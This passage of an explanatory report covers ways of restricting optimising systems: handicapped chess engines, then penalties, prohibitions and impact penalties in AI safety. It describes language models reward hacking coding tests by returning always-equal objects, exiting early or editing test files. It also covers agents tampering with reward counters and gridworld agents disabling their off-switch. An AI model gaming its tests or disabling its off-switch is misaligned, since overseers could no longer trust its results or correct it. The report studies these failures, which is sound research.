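| 19 | 20 | 21% | 0% | 1.8 pawns |

In a quiet position the four candidates may all lie within a tenth of a pawn of each other. Then d is at most a tenth of a pawn, and any move the program picks is nearly as good as the best. Its mistakes therefore come mostly in positions with only one good move, most often a recapture. If the opponent takes a knight and there is only one way to take back, level 0 fails to recapture about half the time, though most beginners would see the move. Another programmer raised this objection to playing lower-ranked moves when brtzsnr asked for advice on adding levels to his engine Zurichess.

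As with Ferdy's method, the handicap doesn't distort the reported scores, but ranking four moves leaves less time to search the best one. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports a loss of about 199 Elo in timed games. This should matter little at low levels, where the program picks its move at a fixed, shallow depth.

According to comments in the code, levels 0 to 19 cover ratings from about 1320 to 3190 on Stockfish's scale for fast games between computers. Users can also enter a rating, which the program converts to a level. A rating of 1800 becomes level 3.35, and the program picks its move at depth 4.

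Lichess needed opponents weaker than level 0. A post on the Lichess forum explains that the site uses a variant of Stockfish that accepts levels down to −20, and that Lichess's level 2 corresponds to −5 with a depth of 5. If the variant uses the same formula, w is 130 and the factor (128 − w)/128 is negative, so the program gives worse moves a bonus of a sixty-fourth of the gap in score. This is negligible when the gap is one pawn. But the code scores a checkmate more than a hundred pawns above ordinary positions, so when a checkmate is available, any candidate that doesn't give mate gets a bonus of more than 1.5 pawns. The random term is worth only about one pawn, too little to offset that bonus.

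That would explain the missed mate in one that Blass saw at this level. On these settings, the program would never play a mate in one unless all its candidate moves gave mate. Lichess's level 3 corresponds to −1, where the factor is still positive, so it should always play a mate it finds. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

The choice rule can also conflict with other parts of the engine. Stockfish can look up exact results for positions with few pieces, and then orders the moves by those results instead of by score. Miloslav Macůrek found that this could make d negative, as he explains in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026). The rule then selected no move, and Stockfish crashed or returned an illegal move. This happened only when the strength limit was on, but it happened even at a setting of 2900.

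### Modelling what a person overlooks

Rollason's article describes how AI Factory's chess program, Treebeard, makes mistakes on purpose. Treebeard examines only about 150,000 positions a second on an ordinary desktop processor, because it analyses the threats and exchanges in each position in detail. That analysis lets it estimate how likely a person is to overlook a given threat.

Before each search, the program gives every square a random error value, so that some squares are easier to overlook than others. It sets these values only once, because otherwise one part of the search might notice a threat that another part had missed. It then adjusts the chance of an oversight for each attacked piece:

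- People watch valuable pieces more closely, above all the king and queen.
- An attack from far away is easier to miss, but an attack along a rank or file is easier to see.
- Several attackers are more noticeable than one.
- A piece that has just moved attracts attention, and one that moved earlier in the line attracts less.
- A defender may have become pinned or tied to another piece during the line, so that it no longer protects anything.
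- Threats deeper in the search are easier to miss. Rollason calls this probably the most important factor.

If the total passes a threshold, Treebeard ignores captures on that square. As a result, it can skip a whole line in its search or evaluate an exchange incorrectly. Treebeard therefore changes its evaluation, but only for threats that a person might plausibly miss.

Rollason tested it on the Fajarowicz trap, an opening trap that follows a natural-looking pawn move by White. Black sacrifices a knight, which White's king captures, and then sacrifices a bishop with check. White has to deal with the check, and Black takes the undefended queen. At a very low level without modelled errors, the program found the trap immediately. With modelled errors, it searched to the same depth and examined the same number of positions, but missed the attack on the queen after the bishop sacrifice.

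Rollason needed noise of up to three quarters of a pawn to get the same mistake from random evaluation, and half a pawn was not enough. He argued that this much noise would outweigh the program's positional judgement in every other position, but he doesn't report any games that show this. Spike adds noise of about this size at all levels below 2050. Volker kept it because occasionally missing the loss of a pawn seemed human to him.

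With modelled errors, Treebeard won 15 to 40 per cent of games in head-to-head tests at the same search depth and number of positions. If these figures count draws as half a win, they mean a loss of 70 to 300 Elo. Weaker levels also need a shallower search, and the lowest ones play much more randomly so that complete beginners can win.

All of this comes from the developer's account of its own product. Rollason admits that AI Factory has no formal way to prove that the play seems human, and relies on the app's popularity and user reviews. Both could equally reflect the app's price or design.

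Pawel Koziol's engine Rodent uses a simpler version of the same idea, which he described in Madsen's discussion. Rodent leaves some moves out of its search, as if it had forgotten them. At stronger levels, it leaves out fewer moves, and only in positions further from the current one. Above a setting of 999, it never leaves out captures of the piece that just moved, and above 1499 it never leaves out moves that escape check.

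Koziol noticed that difficulty levels that could miss escapes from check tended to play unsound sacrificial attacks, probably because the program also missed the opponent's escapes and so judged its own attacks decisive when they weren't. He also couldn't make a level's strength independent of the evaluation function. At weaker levels, versions with a strong bias towards attacking or defending the king clearly beat balanced ones.

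### Programs trained to predict people

A program can also learn human mistakes from human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on games by players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Maia predicts the move a person would play and does no search. The paper reports that Maia matched between 46 and just over 52 per cent of human moves. The lowest figure, from using the 1900 network to predict the moves of players rated 1100, equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version tested. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues give match rates of up to 53 per cent for Maia, about 43 for Leela and about 38 for Stockfish.

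*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' ratings as an input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, trained on sequences of moves, with search | 55.9% |
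| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

These figures depend on the test. The developer of *Nova*, a similar engine, measured 54.8 per cent for Maia-3 and 54.6 for Nova on games from March 2026. The test used by Monroe and colleagues also leaves out all moves after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds, as does Maia-3's training. A model described in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) takes the clock into account, and it beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 in severe time trouble. *Otter* (2026) also adds the remaining time, along with the last 20 moves. In Go, KataGo has a network that imitates human players at different strengths, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the equivalent of Maia.

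Maia's designers changed the objective from winning to predicting people's moves, and retrained the whole system to match. Maia reproduces the mistakes that many players at a given level share, such as overlooking a typical trap, but mistakes that differ from player to player can disappear. Suppose 30 per cent of players find the best move in a position and the other 70 per cent divide equally between seven different errors. The best move is then the most common one, so a program that always plays the most common move gets the position right every time and plays better than the people it imitates. Choosing moves at random in the predicted proportions would avoid this.

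The network can make these mistakes even when it has the relevant information. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.

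Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move. On new positions of this type, the share of best moves at settings below 1200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent, which shows that a small change can undo much of the weakness in these positions. The 82.8 per cent does not measure general playing strength, because they trained a separate layer for each concept and the low starting figure partly reflects how they chose the positions.

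### Which side effects remain

Many of these side effects depend on whether the program keeps searching after the restriction takes effect. A search looks for the highest score, including scores that are high only because of the restriction. With random leaf scores, it finds positions with many moves. With a depth limit, it finds sacrifices that delay a loss until after the limit, and with forgotten replies, it finds attacks that don't work. The depth limit and the forgotten replies don't change the evaluation, so this kind of side effect can occur even when the objective is left alone. Stockfish's skill setting prevents it by acting after the search, but the resulting mistakes are unrelated to what a person would find difficult.

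Distorted scores are more specific to changes in the evaluation. A shallow search can also produce a wrong score, such as the −3 for the bishop sacrifice, but a deeper search of the same position will correct it. Searching deeper doesn't remove a bonus or penalty that is part of the evaluation.

Nearly every method has two other problems. A level that suits one time limit or set of opponents may not suit another, and realistic play is hardest to produce at the level of a complete beginner. For that level, Treebeard plays random moves, Lichess uses negative skill levels and SlowChess searches one position every five seconds. Even Maia-2 puts everybody rated below 1100 in a single category.

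## Penalties and prohibitions on particular behaviour

Most restrictions on game programs aim to make the program weaker. In other settings, a designer often wants a system to stay capable but stop one particular behaviour, so they penalise or forbid it and leave the rest of the objective unchanged. The system then looks for the best plan the new rule doesn't cover, which may be almost the same as its old plan.

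### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI gives people heroin. The story continues like this:

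| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving people any drug on a list | Inventing a drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Building a separate machine to do it |
| Any machine that does so | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it willingly |
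| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the rubbish again |

The AI later becomes capable enough to prevent further edits to its objective. It then finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce huge amounts of their own opiates.

In symbols, let Uᵢ be the objective in round i and Xᵢ the best plan available under it. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they write a penalty Pᵢ and give the AI the objective

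Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

After designers penalise an unacceptable plan, Xᵢ, the AI's best plan looks acceptable. When the AI discovers new options, its best plan becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 88, a new drug 85 and jokes 10. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to −10, and the AI switches to cocaine. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes no difference, because heroin already scores less than cocaine. The AI tells jokes only after the programmers have penalised every plan that scores more than 10, including plans they haven't thought of.

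Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the problem to recur. First, the system must choose plans by what they achieve, so that whatever made the blocked plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. Second, there must be too many possible plans for the designer to describe all the relevant similar ones. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square has the same effect, but nobody can check every way of making a person feel happy. Third, the designer must lack an exact definition of what they want. In chess, the rules supply that definition, so nobody has to keep patching it.

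An instruction to make people happy without doing anything harmful could replace a list of prohibitions only if the system already had the full concept of "harmful". Yudkowsky compares the word to "poisonous", which is one word in English but covers a very complicated set of molecules. A handful of penalties or labelled examples is unlikely to teach the system everything that "harmful" covers. He therefore recommends giving the system a list of approved kinds of plan instead of a growing list of banned ones.

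He also points out that people often respond to laws in this way, replacing a profitable practice with a similar one that is still legal. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's computer program Eurisko did something similar when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each player to keep some ships back as fuel tenders, and Eurisko suggested using warships for this so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow down the exchange, but Eurisko's goal was still to win. Lenat thought the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new ones, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

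### Learning from the patches

A system could also treat each patch as an example of a more general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the designer forbids that too. After a few such patches, the robot could infer that it should not break vases at all. In a more ambitious version of this approach, the robot would infer prohibitions on quite different kinds of harm.

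Whether this works depends on which rule the system infers. "Don't break vases" fits the examples, but so does "don't break vases when somebody might complain". A robot that learned the second rule could satisfy it by hiding the pieces or manipulating its owner. Learning systems often favour simple rules, which helps when the intended rule is the simpler one but is harmful when the simplest explanation of the feedback is that a person disapproves of what they see. Even a single patch requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

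### Penalties have a price

Let U(x) be the value of plan x, and let P(x) measure how much of the unwanted behaviour it contains. With a penalty of weight w, the system chooses the plan that maximises

U(x) − w × P(x)

With a constraint, it chooses the plan that maximises

U(x), subject to P(x) ≤ k

where k is the most the designer will allow. The penalty therefore sets a price for the behaviour, and the system will pay it if the rest of the plan is worth enough.

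In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue that blocking an action can work better than attaching a large negative reward to it, because larger rewards later can outweigh the penalty. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points for tampering with its reward counter but then gains 5 extra points at every step. Tampering lowers its total by 500 points in a run of 100 steps but raises it by 500 in a run of 300. A penalty that works in a short test can therefore fail when the system runs for longer. Leike and colleagues add that errors in the agent's model of the world can make this problem worse. An agent that wrongly expects 20 extra points a step would tamper even in the 100-step run.

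If the outcome is certain and the designer knows the most that a plan can gain from the behaviour, a penalty larger than that gain will rule the behaviour out. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected penalty shrinks with the outcome's probability. For example, a penalty of 1,000 points for an accident with a probability of 0.1 per cent subtracts only 1 point from the plan's expected value.

Constraints also work poorly under uncertainty. Nearly every useful plan carries some risk of an accident, so a designer who allows no risk may leave the system with nothing to do. If the designer allows a risk of up to 0.1 per cent, a plan with a 0.09 per cent risk is acceptable, and the system has no incentive to make it safer. A penalty would at least favour the safer of two otherwise equal plans.

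A constraint also applies only to what it describes. If Yudkowsky's programmers forbade heroin instead of penalising it, the AI would still choose cocaine. Leike and colleagues say the main disadvantage is the extra burden on people, who have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. They suggest that other AI systems could help, or that a trained model could decide which actions to block. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says that designers could probably never make a tripwire, a condition that an agent must not violate, robust against a sufficiently intelligent agent.

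### When every step costs something

Designers often penalize every step slightly to discourage an agent from wasting time. Suppose a goal is worth 10 points and lies 200 steps away, and each step subtracts 0.1 points. Reaching the goal gives 10 − 20 = −10. There is also a pit 10 steps away, and falling into it subtracts 5 points and ends the run. This gives −5 − 1 = −6, which is higher than −10, so the agent jumps into the pit.

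The designer has given the pit a negative value and the goal a positive one, but each step also carries a penalty, so longer plans score lower. With a penalty of c per step, reaching the goal scores 10 − 200c and entering the pit scores −5 − 10c. The two are equal when c = 15/190, or about 0.079.

| Step cost | Total at the goal | Total in the pit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | Goal |
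| 0.05 | 0 | −5.5 | Goal |
| 0.07 | −4 | −5.7 | Goal |
| 0.08 | −6 | −5.8 | Pit |
| 0.1 | −10 | −6 | Pit |

As with the cleaning robot's stair penalty, the whole plan changes at a threshold, and the distance to the goal matters as well. With a step cost of 0.1 and the pit still 10 steps away, the agent walks to any goal less than 160 steps away and jumps into the pit if the goal is further. A designer who tests it only in small rooms won't see the problem. Raising the pit's cost above 9 points or adding a constraint against entering the pit would fix this case.

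A penalty on each step lowers the total reward of longer plans more, so it can change which plan is best, whereas subtracting the same constant from every plan's total would leave their ranking unchanged. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* derives an extreme version of this result, in which agents seek death when all rewards are negative and avoid it when they are positive.

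*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a simple task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the run early. In one variant every reward is −1, so ending early is best, and in the other every reward is +1, so continuing is best. The test exists because many programs that learn from demonstrations wrongly give the end of a run a value of zero. This pushes the agent to finish early if the other rewards they learn are negative, and to delay if they are positive. If finishing early happens to be right for a task, such a program can look better than it is.

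An agent may also respond to a penalty by doing nothing. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes simulated pedestrians that lose reward for the energy they use. Walking at the most efficient speed uses twice as much energy per second as standing still. If the walk takes 10 seconds and the simulation ends after 15, standing still uses less energy than walking. Walking uses less only if the time limit is more than 20 seconds, but longer simulations slow down training. The paper proposes an extra penalty for any pedestrian who hasn't arrived when time runs out. In one version, this penalty equals the energy needed to walk the remaining distance at the most efficient speed, so a pedestrian who never moves loses reward for the whole walk as well as for standing still.

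### What happens to the features left out

A designer who adds penalties one at a time is adding features to the objective, and some features of the world will probably still be missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when a single omission is enough to make full optimisation harmful. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person's utility U depends on L attributes of the world. It is continuous and rises with each attribute.
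- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with each attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
- The system's objective includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. It is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes.
- Each attribute has a minimum, or floor.
- The system pushes its objective as high as it can go, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

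Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum value. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and improve its score.

That alone need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem assumes that for every value of u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, any change that goes too far in one direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then for every objective of this kind, every u and every omitted attribute, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that full optimisation drives the person's utility down to u or below. (If the system never settles, utility may recover between drops.) Without compactness,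 this guarantee of harm fails.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0.

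| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system is useful at first, because revenue and engagement were too low, but it keeps going until the designer is worse off than at the start. The loss is limited here because nothing can fall below 0. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the work among arguments for limiting how strongly a system optimises, and in this example stopping halfway would give the best result.

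Under these assumptions, adding one missing attribute to the objective doesn't remove the problem if another is still missing. But the theorem describes the end state of fully optimising a fixed objective. It doesn't establish how quickly the harm arrives, or how much harm a system with limited abilities will cause.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the objective repeatedly can work. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources that the increase uses. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two. If the objective contains the most sensitive attributes, and the system doesn't waste the resources it takes from the others, then small improvements in the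 objective also improve true utility. The person can keep updating the objective until so many attributes are equally sensitive that it is unclear which to include next. In the example, this happens when all four attributes reach level 5.

The result holds only if the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere with the updates. It also assumes that the system will not destroy large amounts of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. Without this assumption, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the system off immediately. Another option is to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, which is the idea behind general penalties on impact.

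### Learners that found another way

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what a language model does when its trainers close some loopholes and leave another open. They trained a model to solve programming problems, with an incomplete set of automatic tests as the reward. The model could pass these tests without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, stopping the program before a test could fail, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on these tests but less than 10 per cent on a complete set.

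After about 180 training steps, 40 per cent of the model's solutions were hacks. Beigi and colleagues then copied the model and continued training it in several versions, including three in which they closed two loopholes and left one open. Sixty steps later, 49, 54 or 61 per cent of solutions were hacks through the remaining loophole, depending on which one was open. These made up 85 to 91 per cent of all hacks in each version. In the original run, with all three loopholes open, hacking levelled off near 65 per cent, so closing two did little to reduce it.

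Another version used the complete tests as the reward. Hacking fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. When Beigi and colleagues brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Rewarding the model on the complete tests had nearly stopped the hacking, but the model could resume it quickly when it was rewarded again.

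These results fit Yudkowsky's argument, with some reservations. Beigi and colleagues blocked the hacks rather than penalising them, the model hacked often before they intervened, and they chose the three loopholes themselves. The experiment also doesn't show how hard it would have been for the model to find a fourth.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a case where penalties did work. The models could cheat on arithmetic puzzles by editing the file that tested their answers or the file that checked their solutions. The trainers subtracted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward whenever they detected cheating. The models' true performance kept improving, and the effect carried over to other programming tasks. As the penalty rose, one model's rate of cheating fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one set of tasks and from 14 to 3 per cent on another.

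In the training task, every hack required the model to change a file, so an automatic comparison of the files could catch them all, and the model had no similar, unpenalised hack to switch to. The penalty was also less than the full reward of 1, so a detected hack could still earn more than an attempt that failed without hacking, which may explain some of the hacking that remained.

Most tasks don't have such a complete detector. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that found existing answers to programming tasks by retrieving corrections from a project's history, or by copying finished code from a build folder or a parallel source folder. Models could take the same shortcut in several ways, and the designers had to remove each kind of source. These cases came from different environments, though, so they don't show one model switching methods after a patch. *SAGE* (2025), a system that rewrites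 search queries, penalises the model only if the new query is identical to the old one, so changing a single word avoids the penalty.

Changing the reward that makes a behaviour attractive can work better than adding rules against it. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained an agent to create dangerous situations for a mobile robot, so that testers could find possible collisions. Because the agent received reward for risk at every step, it learned to stay near the robot and create moderate risk for a long time. The researchers added rules that ended such runs early, which reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. They then rewarded only the highest risk reached during a run, so prolonging moderate risk earned no extra reward, and they found no more cases of the behaviour in their tests.

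### Do patches add up?

The case for patching relies on the fact that any real system can fail. Carrying out a harmful plan takes a certain level of ability. If the designer blocks the easiest version of the plan, the system has to use a harder one, which requires more ability, and further patches raise the requirement again. More capable systems are harder to build and usually arrive later, so an early system is more likely to fall short. On this view, patching an objective is like debugging a program, and finding a loophole in each new version doesn't show that the work is pointless.

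The patches need only make harm less attractive than some harmless plan, not impossible. Suppose the designer of a system that makes paper clips limits the number of clips, the money it can spend and the time it has, and forbids any plan that causes a death. A plan to spend decades secretly gaining power might get round the limit on clips, but it would break the time limit. A plan to leave dangerous machines running after the deadline might meet the time limit, but it would probably kill somebody. Forbidding deaths makes it much harder to take over the world but hardly any harder to make paper clips.

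Critics reply that the safeguards may all miss the same harmful plans, because the same people wrote them. If each safeguard alone fails to stop a harmful plan 70 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, many safeguards together are very effective. But if in 20 per cent of cases the system finds a kind of plan that none of the designers considered, and that plan gets past every safeguard, then the safeguards together fail at least 20 per cent of the time, however many there are.

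| Safeguards | Harmful plan succeeds, independent failures | Harmful plan succeeds, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 20% |

Patches reduce the risk in both columns. With a shared blind spot, though, the risk never falls below 20 per cent, and the designers can't estimate that figure by counting the loopholes they have already closed. The figure could also rise, because a more capable system may find more plans outside the patches. Patches can also make a system less useful. A planner that ignores everything after the next minute would avoid many long-term schemes, but it couldn't manage a long project. Defenders of patches answer that even generous limits, such as a century or a trillion paper clips, remove most of the gain from extreme plans.

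In the comments on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees that maximising a simple goal with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", but expects sensible designers to avoid building such systems. He would prefer systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replies that the alternative Christiano favours, an agent guided by human approval, would probably still maximise something over a rich space of plans. If so, it would meet the conditions for the same problem.

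Collections of past failures can't show how often patches work. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* about AI systems that surprised their developers, including several that got around limits set by humans. They looked for surprising cases, so they probably wouldn't have included a penalty that worked as intended.

A better test would train a system until it misbehaves, penalise only that behaviour, continue training, and repeat this many times. The people writing the penalties shouldn't know in advance which loopholes exist. At each round, the researchers would measure the total rate of harmful behaviour, including kinds that nobody has penalised, how much training the system needs to find the next loophole, and whether it still does its intended task. If the penalties have a cumulative effect, the total rate should keep falling and each new loophole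 should take longer to find. If the system mostly switches to the nearest unblocked strategy, the rate should return to roughly its old level after each penalty.

The researchers would then have to repeat the test with more capable systems. If twenty patches restrained a weak model but a stronger one quickly got past them, that would support Yudkowsky's concern about growing capability. If the stronger model also needed much longer to get past each additional patch, that would support the case for adding more.

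## Penalties on having any large effect

A designer can penalise an agent for changing the world much at all, instead of listing harmful acts. An agent that changes very little can't do much harm, even of kinds that nobody thought to forbid. This might avoid the cycle in which the agent responds to each new penalty by switching to the nearest unblocked strategy.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write an impact penalty into the reward for each step:

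reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers in this field use "side effect" to mean accidental damage an agent does while pursuing its task. This report uses the term for the side effects of the restriction, which here is the penalty. These depend mostly on the choice of baseline and measure.

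Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Suppose an agent loses 5 points for each object it breaks and 1 point for taking a detour around a vase, and earns 50 points for making an omelette. It then walks around the vase, as it should, but still breaks two eggs for the omelette. A constraint against irreversible changes would prevent it from making the omelette.

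### A vase on a conveyor belt

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Each run lasts 20 steps.

To make the arithmetic simple, suppose the vase will break on step 5 unless the agent takes it off. If the agent takes it off and then puts it back, it breaks on step 7. Let d be 1 when the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise, and let β be 2. The totals then depend on the baseline:

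| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −32 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 50 | 18 | 48 |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back | 22 | 46 | 46 |

The starting state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. The best plan in that column is the right one, but doing nothing scores −32 because the agent loses points for a breakage it didn't cause. It therefore has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that people want. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the sushi. With this baseline, it takes the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it was.

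The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for keeping it intact. An agent that saves the vase and leaves it safe loses 2 points on each of the 16 remaining steps. An agent that saves the vase and then puts it back loses only 4 points in total and still keeps its 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues call putting the vase back "offsetting". A heavier penalty increases the incentive to offset, because the advantage of putting the vase back is 14β, where β is the penalty's weight.

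*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that step only. The agent loses points for a change only when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing it later.

However, comparing the two states directly misses delayed effects. Just after the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. The agent therefore has to predict how both states would develop if it did nothing from then on, and compare the predictions. In the last column, the agent loses 2 points for taking the vase off, because this changes the vase's future, and 2 more for putting it back. It leaves the vase off the belt unless β is above 50. Above 50, the penalty for saving the vase exceeds the reward, so the agent does nothing.

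This baseline also works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent can spill it without penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task at once.

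### Measuring the change

One simple measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for reaching y

where N is the number of steps it takes and γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′).

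A penalty based on whether the agent can return to the starting state reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. The penalty fails in a test where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

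Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, averages the loss of reachability over all states:

d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Pushing a box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so it gets a larger penalty. But each additional piece of damage can add less to the penalty than the one before. A room with ten vases, each whole or broken, has 1,024 possible arrangements. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has broken nine has almost no reason to spare the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could help.

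Turner and colleagues use a broader measure, attainable utility. They calculate how much reward the agent could still collect under each of a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other tasks it might have had. The penalty is the average change in these rewards. Breaking a vase affects every task that involves vases, perhaps including the task the designer should have specified.

Relative reachability as defined above counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that is about to be switched off can do more if it disables the switch, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

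### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these designs in gridworlds, which are small grids containing a few objects. The box test comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite in which each environment has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designer actually wants.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learner for 10,000 runs with each combination of baseline and measure, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. Relative reachability with γ at 0.99 gave these results:

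| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

Only the box test shows a penalty preventing damage. In the other two tests, the agent did fairly well without any penalty, and a bad baseline made the agent do worse. The test conditions also favored the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight values of β for each test using the hidden score, which a designer wouldn't have in practice, and gave the agent a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if it did nothing.

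Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards in the standard setting. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. They called their method attainable utility preservation and changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
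|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Counts only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Learns without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

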